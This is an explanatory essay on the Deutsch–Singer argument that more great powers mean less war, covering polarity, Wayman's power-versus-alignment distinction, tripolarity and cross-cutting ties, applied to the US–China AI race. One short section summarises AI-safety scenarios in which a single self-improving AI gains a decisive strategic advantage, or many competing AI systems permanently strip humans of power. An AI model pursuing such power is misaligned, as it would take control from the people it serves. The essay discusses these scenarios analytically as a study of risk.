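# Do more great powers mean less conflict? The Deutsch–Singer argument and the US–China AI race

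## The 1964 argument and its premises

The Deutsch–Singer argument is the claim that war becomes less frequent and less intense as the number of independent great powers grows. Karl W. Deutsch and J. David Singer gave the claim its best-known form in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability* (1964), an article published in *World Politics*. They counted it among the most widely accepted ideas in classical writing on the balance of power, the doctrine that states keep one another in check by combining against whichever grows too strong. They added an explanation of why the claim should be true, much of it based on counting arguments.

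Deutsch, born in Prague in 1912 (Merritt, Russett and Dahl, *Karl Wolfgang Deutsch*, 2001), was then at Yale. He had been applying ideas from communication theory to politics, and the notes to the 1964 article cite his book *The Nerves of Government* and Colin Cherry's survey of research on human communication. That background helps explain why an argument about war gives such a large part to attention, a scarce capacity for taking in and answering messages. Singer, at the University of Michigan, was still gathering data on the subject when the article came out, so the argument came before the systematic evidence for or against it. His work grew into the Correlates of War project, which supplied data for many later tests of the claim.

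In the early 1950s most of the militarily important states sided with either the United States or the Soviet Union. By 1964 the two blocs were loosening. France had tested its own nuclear weapon, China and the Soviet Union were quarrelling in public, and a number of states, many of them former colonies, refused to join either camp. These changes raised the question of whether a large war was becoming more or less likely. Kenneth Waltz, another American political scientist, argued in 1964 that two superpowers keep the peace better than several can. Deutsch and Singer argued the opposite, though they hoped only that the move from two powers towards several might give humanity some time to look for a more dependable basis for world order.

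### Bipolar and multipolar

The Munich Security Conference's 2025 report uses the basic definition of polarity, which is the number of great powers in the international system. A system with one great power is unipolar, a system with two is bipolar, and a system with three or more is multipolar. Frank Wayman's *Bipolarity and War* (1984) describes a bipolar system as one dominated by two superpowers, each backed by a bloc of relatively weak allies, and a multipolar system as one in which more than two great powers have leading roles.

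A pole, then, is a state, or a bloc acting as one, that is strong and independent enough that the others must plan around it. The independence is easy to forget. When Britain and France seized the Suez Canal in 1956, both had large armed forces and Britain had nuclear weapons, yet the United States was able to rein them in. Wayman cites the episode as Waltz's example of a superpower controlling its own camp. On that occasion, at least, neither ally behaved as a pole. Adding up strong states will therefore overstate the number of poles if some of those states cannot act against the wishes of a patron. (Later scholars also separated how states share out power from how they line up with one another, two things that the debate of 1964 tended to run together.)

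### Two definitions of stability

Deutsch and Singer define stability for both the system as a whole and a single nation. The system's stability is the probability that it keeps its essential characteristics: no single nation becomes dominant, most members survive, and large-scale war does not occur. A nation's stability is the probability that it remains politically independent and keeps its territory intact, without any significant chance of having to fight a "war for survival".

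The two definitions can give different results. In 1772 Russia, Prussia and Austria each annexed part of Poland without fighting one another. The European system remained fairly stable by the first definition, since the great powers kept their balance and most states survived. But Poland lost territory, and later partitions eliminated it as a state. Stability in the first sense does not guarantee that a small state will survive, because it may not be among the "most of the members" that do.

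Deutsch and Singer's definition of a stable system requires the absence of a dominant power as well as peace. If one state were so strong that nobody dared to fight, there would be no large wars, but the system would still be unstable in their sense. Their conclusion about war is narrower than this definition, and evidence on how often wars break out can test only that conclusion.

Lewis Fry Richardson, the English physicist who wrote equations for arms races, used "stable" as engineers and mathematicians usually do, to describe a system that returns to equilibrium after a disturbance. By that definition, two rivals could stay heavily armed for decades and still count as stable, as long as their level of armament was steady and recovered from disturbances. Deutsch and Singer would still want to know how likely the two were to go to war.

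### From more powers to less war

The reasoning runs through four premises to a conclusion:

1. More independent actors create more possible pairings between them.
2. More pairings create ties that cut across any one quarrel, so that opponents on one issue become partners on another.
3. More actors leave each state with a smaller share of its attention for any one rival.
4. Below some share of attention, hostility and arms races do not escalate.
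5. Therefore war becomes less frequent and less intense as the number of independent actors grows.

Among *n* actors there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs that can deal with each other, and the literature calls each pair an interaction opportunity. As *n* increases, the number of pairs rises and the share of attention a state can give each of the others falls. A state that divides its external attention equally gives each of them 1/(*n* − 1) of it.

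| Independent actors | Possible pairs | Share of attention for each other actor, if equal |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% |
| 3 | 3 | 50% |
| 4 | 6 | 33% |
| 5 | 10 | 25% |
| 6 | 15 | 20% |
| 10 | 45 | 11% |

Adding a third power cuts the share of attention that each of the original two can give the other from 100 to 50 per cent, whereas adding a sixth only cuts it from 25 to 20 per cent. If the mechanism works at all, most of the benefit comes from the first few powers added.

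Having more pairs of powers does not by itself restrain anyone, so the argument also depends on a link between the number of pairs and the kind of ties that form within them. In Wayman's summary, every conflict in a bipolar world sets members of one side against members of the other, and each side comes to see the other as *the* enemy. When there are more powers, their dealings become more varied. Two governments that disagree over a border may need each other's votes on trade. Each then has a reason not to treat the other as an enemy on everything, and this makes implacable hostility less likely to develop.

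But having more pairs only makes such ties possible. Six states in two tight camps of three have fifteen pairs, the same number as six unattached states. Nine of those pairs run between the camps, and if every dispute falls along that line, each new one deepens the same division. If each camp acts as a single bloc, there are in practice two actors and one pair. Premise 2 is therefore a claim about how states behave, so the formula cannot settle it. The argument also depends heavily on the word "independent" in premise 1.

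Deutsch and Singer's argument from attention also requires the assumption that a nation must give another some minimum percentage of its external attention before it starts to behave in ways that lead towards armed conflict. If the minimum were 30 per cent, for example, four powers could each give every rival enough attention to reach it, since each rival would get a third, but with five powers each rival would get only a quarter. A new power therefore makes a difference only if its arrival pushes the shares below the minimum. A sixth power would have no further effect, because every pair would already be below it.

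The argument applies the same reasoning to arms races. In the kind of race Richardson described, two rival states each arm in response to the other's arms. According to the argument, a government that has to watch several other states reacts less strongly to any one of them, so an escalating race between two states becomes less likely.

The argument depends heavily on that minimum and on the assumption that governments divide their attention equally. The arithmetic determines only the average share. A government that spends 60 per cent of its attention on one enemy is above a 30 per cent minimum no matter how many other powers exist, and governments do focus on some enemies more than others. The argument therefore needs the average share to be a fair guide to the share that goes to the most feared rival, and whether it is remains an empirical question.

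The two arguments here are independent, because cross-cutting ties could restrain states even if attention were unlimited, and divided attention could slow an arms race even between states with no common interests. The political scientist Patrick James closely connects them in a restatement quoted by Russia in Global Affairs. He writes that a larger set of major powers has more interaction opportunities, and each notable state directs a smaller share of its attention to any other. Sporadic conflicts then involve different subsets of states, and hostility is less likely to build up in the system as a whole. James adds the condition "all other things being equal". He allows for many conflicts but argues that they do not accumulate along a single division between states.

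Deutsch and Singer conclude that both the frequency and the intensity of war should fall, but their premises don't guarantee that the two fall together. A system could have a few very large wars or frequent small ones, and in either case only one part of the conclusion would hold.

### What the authors conceded

Deutsch and Singer expected a multipolar system to destroy itself in the long run, even if its members followed balance-of-power rules. In their model, states disappear through conquest and merger, and unless new ones arise as quickly, the number of powers falls. There are then fewer pairs of powers, and each power's attention is less divided. A note in the paper cites the historian Arnold Toynbee's figures for the Italian city states, whose number fell from 70 or 80 in 1300 to 10 in 1527, an average loss of a little under one per cent of the remaining states each year. Deutsch and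 Singer still thought tight bipolar systems were substantially worse in both the short and the long run, so their claim for multipolarity is comparative.

This concession probably explains why Cusack (2020), in *Karl Deutsch and Realist Theory in International Politics*, ranks the article among the most insightful and systematic critiques of mainstream Realism, the school that explains world politics by the competition of self-interested states for power and security. The ranking would otherwise be surprising, because Deutsch and Singer agree with the balance-of-power theorists, many of them Realists, that several powers are safer than two. They differ from that tradition in expecting such a system to eventually eliminate its own members. They therefore saw the balance of power as a way of buying time and looked for something better to replace it.

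Their second reservation concerns nuclear weapons. They thought a more multipolar world would provide that time if governments could slow or control the spread of the bomb. This condition is hard to reconcile with the rest of their argument, because in the 1960s the most conspicuous way for a state to show its independence of the superpowers was to build its own bomb, as France had done and as China did in October 1964, six months after the article appeared. *Nuclear Technology, Multipolarity, and International Stability* (1966) describes the conflict between the two views. Traditional theory favoured a system of several powers over a system of two, other things being equal, while arms-control theorists generally saw each additional independent nuclear power as a direct threat to stability. Deutsch and Singer needed new powers that were strong enough for the superpowers to plan around but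 mostly lacked nuclear weapons, the most obvious means of forcing the superpowers to do so.

Deutsch and Singer state their last reservation in a footnote. Their argument leaves out the effects of radical changes in the quantity or effectiveness of weapons, and of a build-up of existing weapons of mass destruction to very high levels. This is a large omission, because divided attention can help only where hostility needs time and sustained attention to grow. A new weapon that gives an advantage to whoever strikes first, or that lets one state overtake all the others, could bring on a war or a conquest without any long build-up, and divided attention would then do little to prevent it.

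### "Multipolar" in writing on AI safety

Researchers who study how advanced AI could go catastrophically wrong also use the word "multipolar", but in a different sense. Following the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 work, they use "poles" to mean AI systems or the projects that build them. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) contrasts two futures. In the "singleton" scenario, one system improves itself until it has a decisive strategic advantage, which the paper defines as effective countermeasures against every possible move by its opponents. In the multipolar scenario, no system gains such an advantage, perhaps because a treaty between governments holds development back. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) describes a similar situation, in which many AIs compete and none secures an overwhelming and permanent lead.

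This literature is also concerned with a different danger. Deutsch and Singer care about peace among the poles. In Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), a catastrophe can come from one AI system or from many of comparable ability that compete and coordinate with one another. The test is whether humans have permanently lost power, so even perfect peace among the AI systems would not rule out a catastrophe.

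If one country hosted five rival AI developers and no other country had any, the world would be multipolar in AI projects but not in states. In the rest of this report, "poles" means states, or blocs acting as one.

The United States and China lead in frontier AI, the most capable systems at a given time, and their rivalry gives each a reason to develop it faster or less carefully than it otherwise would. If Deutsch and Singer were right, further AI powers such as the European Union, the United Kingdom, India or the Gulf states might divide the two leaders' attention and give them shared partners. That depends on whether these powers are independent enough to count as poles, and on whether AI is one of the radical changes in weapons that the 1964 argument left out.

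## Two meanings of polarity: power and alignment

The number of great powers shows how power is divided among states but not who is on whose side, and the Deutsch–Singer argument depends on both. Wayman separated the two in 1984. He pictures every state as having a weight, which is its power, and a position, with the distance between states representing hostility rather than geography. Canada and the United States are close because war between them is unthinkable, whereas Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organisation were extremely distant when he wrote.

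Weight and position give him four definitions:

1. A system is "power bipolar" when two hostile powers outweigh all others by enough that each can defend itself without help.
2. It is "power multipolar" when capabilities are more evenly spread and hostility is still high.
3. It is "cluster bipolar" when most or all states sit in two tight, mutually hostile groups, and few or none act as go-betweens or have loyalties on both sides.
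4. It is "cluster multipolar" when states are more evenly scattered, with many possible go-betweens and many cross-cutting loyalties to moderate hostility.

"Cluster" refers to alignment, so a cluster bipolar system is one that is bipolar in alignment. On each dimension a system is either bipolar or multipolar, but any combination of the two dimensions is possible. Europe went through all four in about fifty years:

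| | Multipolar in alignment | Bipolar in alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Multipolar in power | After the First World War, before Hitler's rise | Second World War |
| Bipolar in power | Early 1970s | Early 1950s |

During the Second World War, nearly every important state belonged to one of two coalitions, but no two powers dominated, because Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union needed one another to survive. By the early 1970s, two powers clearly dominated, but the camps around them had loosened. Wayman sees this loosening more in trade and economic ties than in the alliances, which had only partly dissolved.

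Whether the early 1970s combination can last is less clear. Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing argued that two dominant powers tend to draw the lesser states into a camp around each. If so, bipolarity in power would lead to bipolarity in alignment. Wayman found almost no correlation between his measures of the two (0.01 for 1815–1965), but other researchers found a positive one for 1948–1973. He suggests that dominant powers may draw in lesser states only when power is extremely concentrated, as in the late 1940s, or that ideology caused much of the clustering. For a rivalry between two superpowers, the Cold War result is probably more relevant than the one for 1815–1965.

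### What remains of the quarrel with Waltz

Waltz's case for two powers rests on their self-sufficiency. A superpower that does not need its allies can leave one of them isolated until it gives up an extreme position. Germany could not do this in 1914. It feared enemies on two fronts and had only one European ally, Austria-Hungary, so it gave that ally a "blank check" in its dispute with Serbia, and the dispute pulled in most of Europe. Wayman finds the same pattern in ancient Greece. Athens could not let Corcyra's navy fall to Corinth, and Sparta could not do without Corinth's wealth, so a quarrel between Corcyra and Corinth drew Athens and Sparta into war. This argument concerns the distribution of power, and it implies that the wars that do break out stay smaller if two states dominate.

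Deutsch and Singer's argument from cross-cutting ties is about alignment. It implies less fighting over time if states are not grouped into two camps. Both claims can be true at the same time, and Wayman concludes that the safest modern combination is two dominant powers with many ties between the camps, though his own statistics support this only mildly.

Wayman's reconciliation supports less of Deutsch and Singer's argument than it seems to. They reason from the number of independent actors, but in his version extra great powers are unnecessary and may do harm. The states that help keep the peace are those with friendly ties to both sides, and they need not be strong. Wayman therefore favoured diverse alliances but wanted governments to discourage any spread of weapons technology that might erode the two superpowers' lead.

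However polarity is defined, Deutsch and Singer disagree with Waltz about the effect of having many rivals at once, and only evidence can settle the disagreement. Both sides accept that governments in a multipolar world have more to watch. Deutsch and Singer thought that this divided attention would slow the build-up of hostility between any two states, while Waltz thought that it would lead governments to miscalculate. Waltz (2000) still held that uncertainty about states' relative capabilities multiplies as the number of states grows, and that the strength and cohesion of coalitions are hard to estimate.

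Wayman adds an important condition to the attention argument. A government can fix its attention on one enemy if the system is completely bipolar in *either* sense, because all its important opponents then form a single pole. Its attention is divided only as the system becomes multipolar in both senses. The combination he recommends would therefore provide cross-cutting ties but do little to divide the two leaders' attention.

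### Rich allies, unions and weak third powers

Deciding which states count as poles is harder than it looks from the definitions. Motin (2024), in *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd*, uses a demanding military test from the political scientist John Mearsheimer. A great power must have a reasonable prospect of turning an all-out conventional war with the strongest state into a long struggle that leaves that state seriously weakened, though it need not be able to win. In the nuclear age, it also needs nuclear weapons that would survive an attack. By this test, Motin counts three great powers today: the United States, China and Russia.

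Germany and Japan fail because, despite their wealth, they have neither large armed forces nor nuclear weapons. Wealth can be converted into military power, but not automatically. The Stimson Center's *Assumption Testing* (2023), a policy paper from a Washington think tank, points out that the United States had only the nineteenth-largest military in the world in 1939 and by far the most powerful one five years later. Qatar, however, is extremely rich per person but has only about 300,000 citizens, too few for a large army. The type of industry also matters, because a car factory can switch to making weapons more readily than a call centre can.

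The obstacle for Germany and Japan is largely political. The Stimson Center argues that American security guarantees give allies little incentive to develop their own forces. Their dependence could therefore end if American, German or Japanese policy changed. Until then, a rival planning for war has to treat their choices as closely tied to American ones.

The French president, Emmanuel Macron, has said that Europe should seek to be a third pole. Motin replies that the European Union is an international organisation with no armed forces or unified command of its own, and that it would probably lose cohesion without the American guarantee. Yet the EU has great influence over trade and technical standards worldwide, as the Stimson Center notes. Its twenty-seven governments can act together on product rules, but they decide separately on war. Waltz would not have called the EU a great power,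 since he required that a state not be vastly outmatched in any of the main elements of power. His standard suits a general war but may be too strict for a contest over a single technology, where a bloc without an army could still force the others to plan around it.

Russia is much weaker than the United States and China in wealth and population, but Motin counts it as a third great power because of its armed forces, largely self-sufficient arms industry and nuclear arsenal. He notes that Austria-Hungary and Italy ranked as great powers before the Second World War even though they lagged in industry and technology. Øystein Tunsjø, by contrast, calls the present system bipolar and sees no third state with a combined capability comparable to that of the United States or China.

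Motin takes a numerical example from the political scientist Randall Schweller. Suppose A has nine units of power, B six and C three, and two of them join to destroy the third and divide its power roughly in proportion to their own.

| Allies | Defeated power | Strength of the survivors |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | C | A 11, B 7 |
| A and C | B | A 13, C 5 |
| B and C | A | B 12, C 6 |

The two weaker powers, B and C, each do best by allying with the other against A, the strongest. Before any fighting, B and C together have nine units, as many as A. So C can decide whether A faces an equal, though it has only a third of A's strength. If C had one unit, B and C together would have only seven, and A could worry about C much less. A third power therefore matters if it is strong enough to tip the balance, even if it is much weaker than the leader.

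### Why three may differ from four or five

Motin argues that tripolarity, a system of exactly three great powers, is a separate type and the most warlike one, whereas most writers treat it as the smallest case of multipolarity. Any cooperation between two of the three threatens the survival of the third, which has no fourth power to turn to. If one of them collapses, the other two must rush to seize what is left, because whichever gets less will face a much stronger neighbour.

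R. Harrison Wagner had reached the opposite conclusion in 1986. He considered three equal powers, A, B and C. If A conquered B, C would face a state twice its size and could never catch up, so C must come to B's aid. Every potential attacker can foresee this, so none attacks. The argument holds only if C acts in time and prefers rescuing B to sharing in the conquest. Motin essentially replies that the two-against-one coalition Wagner relies on for defence can also form for attack.

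Motin's evidence comes from the eastern Mediterranean in the third century BC and from China in the third and sixth centuries AD. In these systems he counts nine wars that involved most of the great powers and threatened the survival of at least one. The second-strongest power started seven of them, and the weakest started none. Three ancient cases are weak evidence for a general law, and other scholars would count the poles in them differently. Motin finds no clear modern example before the present.

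If he is right, though, this is a problem for Deutsch and Singer. Their argument about divided attention implies that adding a third power should help more than adding any later one, yet it would be the most dangerous addition. Wayman's distinction suggests a possible reason. Once two of three powers ally, the system is multipolar in power but bipolar in alignment. The allies can stop watching each other and turn on the third, which faces a single hostile coalition. Motin describes China and Russia as working together against the United States in this way.

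### Four descriptions of the present

Motin considers today's world tripolar and Tunsjø considers it bipolar, while other scholars call it unipolar or multipolar. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth describe it as "partial unipolarity", citing America's global military reach, the dollar and China's lack of a comparable network of allies. The Stimson Center prefers "unbalanced multipolarity", in which the United States and China are pre-eminent but second-rank powers such as Japan, the United Kingdom, Germany, India, Turkey and France also matter.

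Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. The Correlates of War project's index of national capabilities gives weight to population and industrial output. It puts China ahead of the United States as early as the 1990s, a ranking few observers believe. The political scientist Michael Beckley multiplies a country's output by its output per person, to allow for the cost of supporting a large population, and his measure puts China far behind. If two countries have equal output but one has four times the population, the more populous one scores a quarter as high.

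Thresholds also make the classification sensitive to how power is measured. Quantitative studies typically call a system unipolar if one state holds half of all power resources, bipolar if two states together do, and multipolar if it takes three or more. If the two leaders hold 30 and 22 per cent, the system is bipolar. An index that gives less weight to population might lower the second figure to 17, which would make the same world multipolar. The result also depends on which states' resources are included in the total. Wayman counts only the capabilities of the major powers, and by his rule about two-thirds of the years from 1815 to 1965 were bipolar in power, including much of the nineteenth century, the standard example of an age with several great powers. Classifying without numbers is no more reliable. The Stimson Center compares three analyses that classify 1919 in three different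 ways.

Some of the evidence for multipolarity is about alignment rather than power. The Stimson Center cites Mark Leonard's figures that the American and communist camps together produced 88 per cent of world output in 1950, and that the same groups of countries now produce 57 per cent. A much larger share of the world economy now lies outside the old camps, but this does not show that any state there is a pole, because the increase could be spread across a hundred small economies.

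The Stimson list has the reverse problem. It ranks states by capability, and five of its six second-rank powers are treaty allies of the United States. A strict test of independence could remove several of them. The Stimson paper also notes that policymakers tend to favour whichever system they think best for the United States. The same caution might apply to the paper itself, which urges Washington to embrace multipolarity. Its advice still fits Wayman's distinction well. Washington cannot decide how many great powers there are, but it can influence how far the others divide into two camps by building a bloc against China or declining to.

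### What a candidate pole must have

A state counts as a pole only if it can seriously harm the strongest states or tip the balance between them. Wealth counts if the state can turn it into usable power before the contest is decided. In a contest over AI, the relevant capabilities would include chips, computing power, researchers and models, and a state could have these without a large army.

A great power also needs independence from any patron, including the ability to keep going if the patron cuts off supplies. Motin regards India as the closest to joining his three great powers but leaves it out because it still depends on foreign weapons, technology and natural resources. Independence is a matter of degree, since no state makes everything it uses. A dependence disqualifies a candidate when another government can use it to overrule the candidate on the issue in question.

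Finally, the others must be unable to plan without taking its behaviour into account. Attention alone is not enough. Cuba had Washington's attention in October 1962 because of the Soviet missiles there, which Moscow then removed without Cuba's consent.

The Deutsch–Singer argument predicts that new poles will draw attention away from existing rivals. If states count as poles only when they pass this last test, the prediction is true by definition. To test the argument fairly, one would have to identify the new powers by their capability and independence, then check whether the two leaders give each other less attention.

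## How cross-cutting ties are supposed to restrain conflict

The 1964 argument has two halves, one about divided attention and the other about cross-cutting ties. According to the second, more independent powers form more pairs, and the resulting ties make opponents in one dispute partners in another.

### More pairs along the same line

Suppose the actors form two camps of nearly equal size that oppose each other in every dispute. The third column below counts the pairs of actors in opposite camps. The last column gives the number of ways all n actors could divide into two sides, which is 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1.

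| Actors | Pairs | Pairs across a single dividing line | Possible two-sided line-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 10 | 6 | 15 |
| 10 | 45 | 25 | 511 |

Going from two actors to ten adds forty-four pairs. If the ten split into the same two camps on every issue, five on each side, twenty-four of the new pairs are opponents and twenty are allies, and no tie crosses the divide. The last column, which counts the possible ways to split into two camps, is closer to what Deutsch and Singer's argument needs. Ten states can split in 511 ways, but opponents on one issue become partners on another only if the states actually split in several of those ways.

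Counting pairs has also produced odd results in research. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita measured multipolarity by counting the pairs among clusters of allied states. One of his eleven clusters for 1960 consisted of Finland and Mongolia, and including it raised the count from forty-five pairs to fifty-five. Wayman objects that the formula gives Finland and Mongolia the same effect as NATO. The formula also places the 1950s among the four most multipolar decades, whereas Wayman's measure, which covers only the major powers, ranks them as the most bipolar decade since the Napoleonic Wars.

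### Feuds, factions and voters

The idea that conflicts can hold a society together is older than the study of polarity. The German sociologist Georg Simmel argued in *The Sociology of Conflict* that people who quarrel still have a relationship, unlike people who are indifferent to each other. In 1908 he described how individuals belong to several social circles that only partly overlap. The American sociologist Lewis Coser later drew on these ideas to argue that many criss-crossing conflicts make a society more stable by preventing a basic split along one axis. He added that people who belong to many groups commit only part of themselves to each conflict. Coser limited the claim to "flexible" social structures, which tolerate open conflict, in a passage reproduced in University of Minnesota Duluth's *Sociological Theory*.

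The best-known case comes from anthropology. Max Gluckman's *Мир в междоусобном противостоянии* (2011) is a Russian translation of "The Peace in the Feud", his 1955 radio lecture on the Nuer, a cattle-keeping people of the upper Nile. It draws on two books by the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard. A Nuer tribe could have 60,000 or more members. It had well-known rules about what a killer or an adulterer owed, but no chief or court could enforce them. In this respect the Nuer resemble states more than a country's citizens do.

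If a man was killed, his relatives in the male line had to take revenge on the killer's group or accept cattle as compensation. Two customs divided these groups, although in theory each was united.

The first was that men moved between communities. A man who quarreled at home might go to live with his mother's brother, so relatives who were obliged to avenge one another were often scattered. But whole local communities joined a fight, so a man could be called on to fight his own kin. A relative of the killer who lived among the victim's family was also an easy target. Gluckman supposes that this danger pushed the killer's family to offer cattle as compensation, though he says Evans-Pritchard does not report this.

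The other custom barred a man from marrying within his clan or marrying anyone related to him within six generations, so the men of one vengeance group took wives from many other groups. This gave each man reasons to stay on good terms with his in-laws. His wife could make his life unpleasant if he quarrelled with them, and the Nuer greatly feared that the curse of a mother's brother could ruin a young man's cattle and crops. In a feud with his wife's family, such a man wanted a settlement even if his cousins did not, so both sides included people with something to gain from peace.

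These ties restrained conflict only over short distances. Floods and drought forced neighbouring groups to drive their herds across one another's land, so neighbours needed peace to survive. Groups at opposite ends of a tribe did not need peace with each other, and feuds between them could continue without compensation. Districts that fought each other also joined forces against a more distant enemy. Restraint came from mutual need, so having more groups helped only if it gave people more neighbours they depended on. A new great power on which neither rival depended would increase the number of pairs of powers but, like a distant Nuer district, would add little restraint.

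The lecture became part of *Custom and Conflict in Africa*, a book of six BBC talks. According to Times Higher Education, its central claim was that cross-cutting ties of allegiance and conflict keep a society together. That does not hold everywhere. In *Turkish Village*, Stirling (1965) reports being told that when two lineages fought, the others should step in to stop them. One informant in the village of Elbashï denied this, and Stirling thought him realistic because the whole village had split into two factions in recent fighting.

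Pluralist theories of democracy apply similar reasoning to voters and parties. James Madison argued in the 1780s that a large republic would contain so many factions that none could easily become a lasting majority and oppress the rest. In the twentieth century, Robert Dahl and Seymour Martin Lipset developed the idea into a theory of why democracies are stable. For example, a socialist party with both Protestant and Catholic voters cannot take an extreme position on religion without losing some of them. But democracies also have courts, police and regular elections, so a losing party can expect another chance, while a state that loses a war may not get one. The Nuer are therefore a better comparison for great powers, even though their groups were much smaller.

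### How a tie restrains a government

Suppose that states A and C quarrel over territory but work together on trade. A's exporters and trade ministry will want the territorial dispute kept small, while its army may not. These divided loyalties resemble those of the Nuer husband with in-laws on the other side. But a Nuer man could press his own relatives directly, whereas exporters have influence only if their government listens to them, so they can't restrain a leader who is able to ignore them.

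Even a government with no divided loyalties has to consider what it would lose by attacking. Suppose seizing the territory would be worth 5 to A after its losses from fighting, and C's cooperation on trade is worth 3. If A attacked and lost that cooperation, it would still be better off by 2. If C also cooperated on something else worth 3, A would give up 6 to gain 5 and would do better to hold back. Several modest ties can therefore restrain a government even when no single tie would.

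This only works if C is hard to replace. If A could recover most of the lost trade by dealing with E and F, it would lose little by attacking C, and a world with more powers offers more replacements. There is some evidence for this. *Networks of Military Alliances, Wars, and International Trade* (Jackson and Nei, 2014) cites a study by Martin, Mayer and Thoenig of trade and military disputes from 1950 to 2000. Two countries tended to have fewer disputes when they traded more with each other, but were more likely to go to war when they traded more with the rest of the world. So the first premise of the 1964 argument may partly undermine the second, because having more partners creates new ties but also reduces the loss from breaking any one of them.

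Changing coalitions add a further restraint, because if A expects to need C's help in a later dispute, it has a reason not to humiliate C now. One shared position, however, is weak evidence that an opponent will be useful again. During the Suez crisis of 1956, the United States and the Soviet Union both demanded that Britain and France withdraw from Egypt, while opposing each other over the Soviet invasion of Hungary. Agreeing on Suez didn't make them any less hostile in general. A government that expects to face the same enemy on almost everything gains little by being moderate.

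### Intermediaries

A state can also calm a quarrel by acting as an intermediary, which Wayman distinguishes from having a cross-cutting tie. If the two camps are at −1 and +1 on a line that represents a single issue, and the intermediary is at 0, the camps are 2 apart but the intermediary is only 1 from each, so it can have tolerable relations with both. France offered the United States and North Vietnam a neutral meeting place in Paris in 1968. An intermediary can also propose terms that a government would reject if they came from its enemy, which is how Wayman describes Henry Kissinger's diplomacy in the Middle East. In rare cases, the two sides let the intermediary decide the dispute.

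A cross-cutting tie joins opponents directly on a different issue, without an intermediary. Egypt and Saudi Arabia fought each other in Yemen in the 1960s, but Wayman suggests that their common hostility to Israel would have kept them closer than they otherwise would have been.

Among the Nuer, a ritual expert known as a "man of the earth" sheltered the killer and negotiated with the victim's family, but he could not force anyone to accept his terms. Marriages between the killer's and victim's groups gave people on both sides a reason to want an agreement, which presumably made his work easier.

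Cross-cutting ties require at least two issues that both sides care about, but they don't always require a third power, and when they do, one may be enough. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, and they signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. An additional power helps mainly if it creates new disputes that put the two rivals on the same side.

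### Four states and three issues

A small example separates the number of ties from their pattern. Four states, A, B, C and D, divide two against two on each of three issues:

| Issue | Reinforcing alignments | Cross-cutting alignments |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | A and B against C and D | A and B against C and D |
| Trade | A and B against C and D | A and C against B and D |
| Migration | A and B against C and D | A and D against B and C |

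The number of issues on which each pair agrees is then:

| Pair | Reinforcing | Cross-cutting |
|---|---|---|
| A–B | 3 | 1 |
| C–D | 3 | 1 |
| A–C | 0 | 1 |
| A–D | 0 | 1 |
| B–C | 0 | 1 |
| B–D | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 6 | 6 |

Both versions have the same states, the same issues and the same total amount of agreement. In the reinforcing version, states agree only within their own camp, so four pairs have nothing in common. In the cross-cutting version, every pair agrees on one issue, so if the two states fought, each would lose a partner on that issue.

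Spreading disagreements this way removes the friendships along with the worst enmities. Each pair gains one point for every agreement and loses one for every disagreement. With reinforcing alignments, A and B score +3, as do C and D, while every pair across the line scores −3. With cross-cutting alignments, all six pairs score −1. This fits the 1964 argument, which allows for many conflicts as long as they do not pile up between the same opponents, but it is less comforting for a state that relies on a firm ally for its defence.

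Three states can produce the same pattern. If A and B oppose C on one issue, A and C oppose B on another, and B and C oppose A on a third, every pair agrees on exactly one issue. Cross-cutting coalitions therefore require only three states.

The scores above also give every issue equal weight. If the weights differ, the score for A and B is the weight of territory minus the weights of trade and migration. When territory weighs more than the other two combined, A and B have a positive score, as do C and D, and all the other pairs have negative scores. The four states are then back in two camps, even though none of them has changed its position on any issue.

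### Inflaming a second issue

Wayman points out that cross-cutting divisions can also increase hostility. A state threatened on one issue has an incentive to inflame another to split its opponents. Many Arab governments disliked Soviet communism, so the Soviet Union won favour with the militant ones by arming them against Israel. The Saudi monarchy, threatened by Arab radicals, could protect itself by taking the lead in financing the same struggle. Wayman sees a similar tactic in American politics, where Republicans, in a minority on economic questions, used fear of communism and crime to win over Democratic voters, which embittered public life.

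In the four-state example, suppose A fears C and D over territory and stirs up the trade dispute until its weight rises from 1 to 3. A's score with C rises from −1 to +1, so C is now on A's side. The score between B and D rises by the same amount, making them partners against A and C. The scores of the other four pairs fall from −1 to −3. A has split its opponents, but overall hostility has increased, and the four states are now divided into two camps, which they weren't before.

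The tactic hurts the state that uses it, because A's score with B, its old partner over territory, is among those that fall to −3. A government will hesitate to inflame a second issue if it has valuable partners on the other side of it. The Soviet Union had few such partners in Israel's camp. So the restraint is strongest among states that all need one another, and weakest where a powerful outsider can stir up a quarrel that hurts others.

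### The pull towards two camps

Structural balance theory implies that cross-cutting patterns will not last. The theory grew out of psychologist Fritz Heider's 1946 work and treats every relationship as either friendly or hostile. Three states form a balanced triangle if all are friends, or if two friends share an enemy. A triangle is unbalanced if one state has two friends who are enemies, because that state will come under pressure to choose between them. It is also unbalanced if all three are enemies, because any two could gain by combining against the third. The theory predicts that relationships change until every triangle is balanced.

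If that happens, and every pair is either friendly or hostile, the states must form at most two camps. Consider any state A. Two friends of A must be friends with each other, or A would have two friends at odds. Two enemies of A must also be friends, or all three would be mutual enemies. A friend of A and an enemy of A must be enemies, or that friend would be friends with both A and A's enemy. So A and its friends form one camp and its enemies form the other. If A has no enemies, all the states are in a single camp.

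The theory is weak on triangles of three enemies, because hostile states do not always manage to combine. If such triangles can persist, the proof no longer limits the number of camps to two. A bigger problem here is that the theory gives each relationship only one sign. In the cross-cutting example, each issue on its own is perfectly balanced, with two camps, but the camps differ from issue to issue. Pressure to choose sides appears only when governments add up the issues to reach a single verdict on each of the other states. All six pairs then come out slightly hostile, every triangle has three enemies, and each state has a reason to look for an ally. How governments judge one another therefore matters as much as the pattern of their interests.

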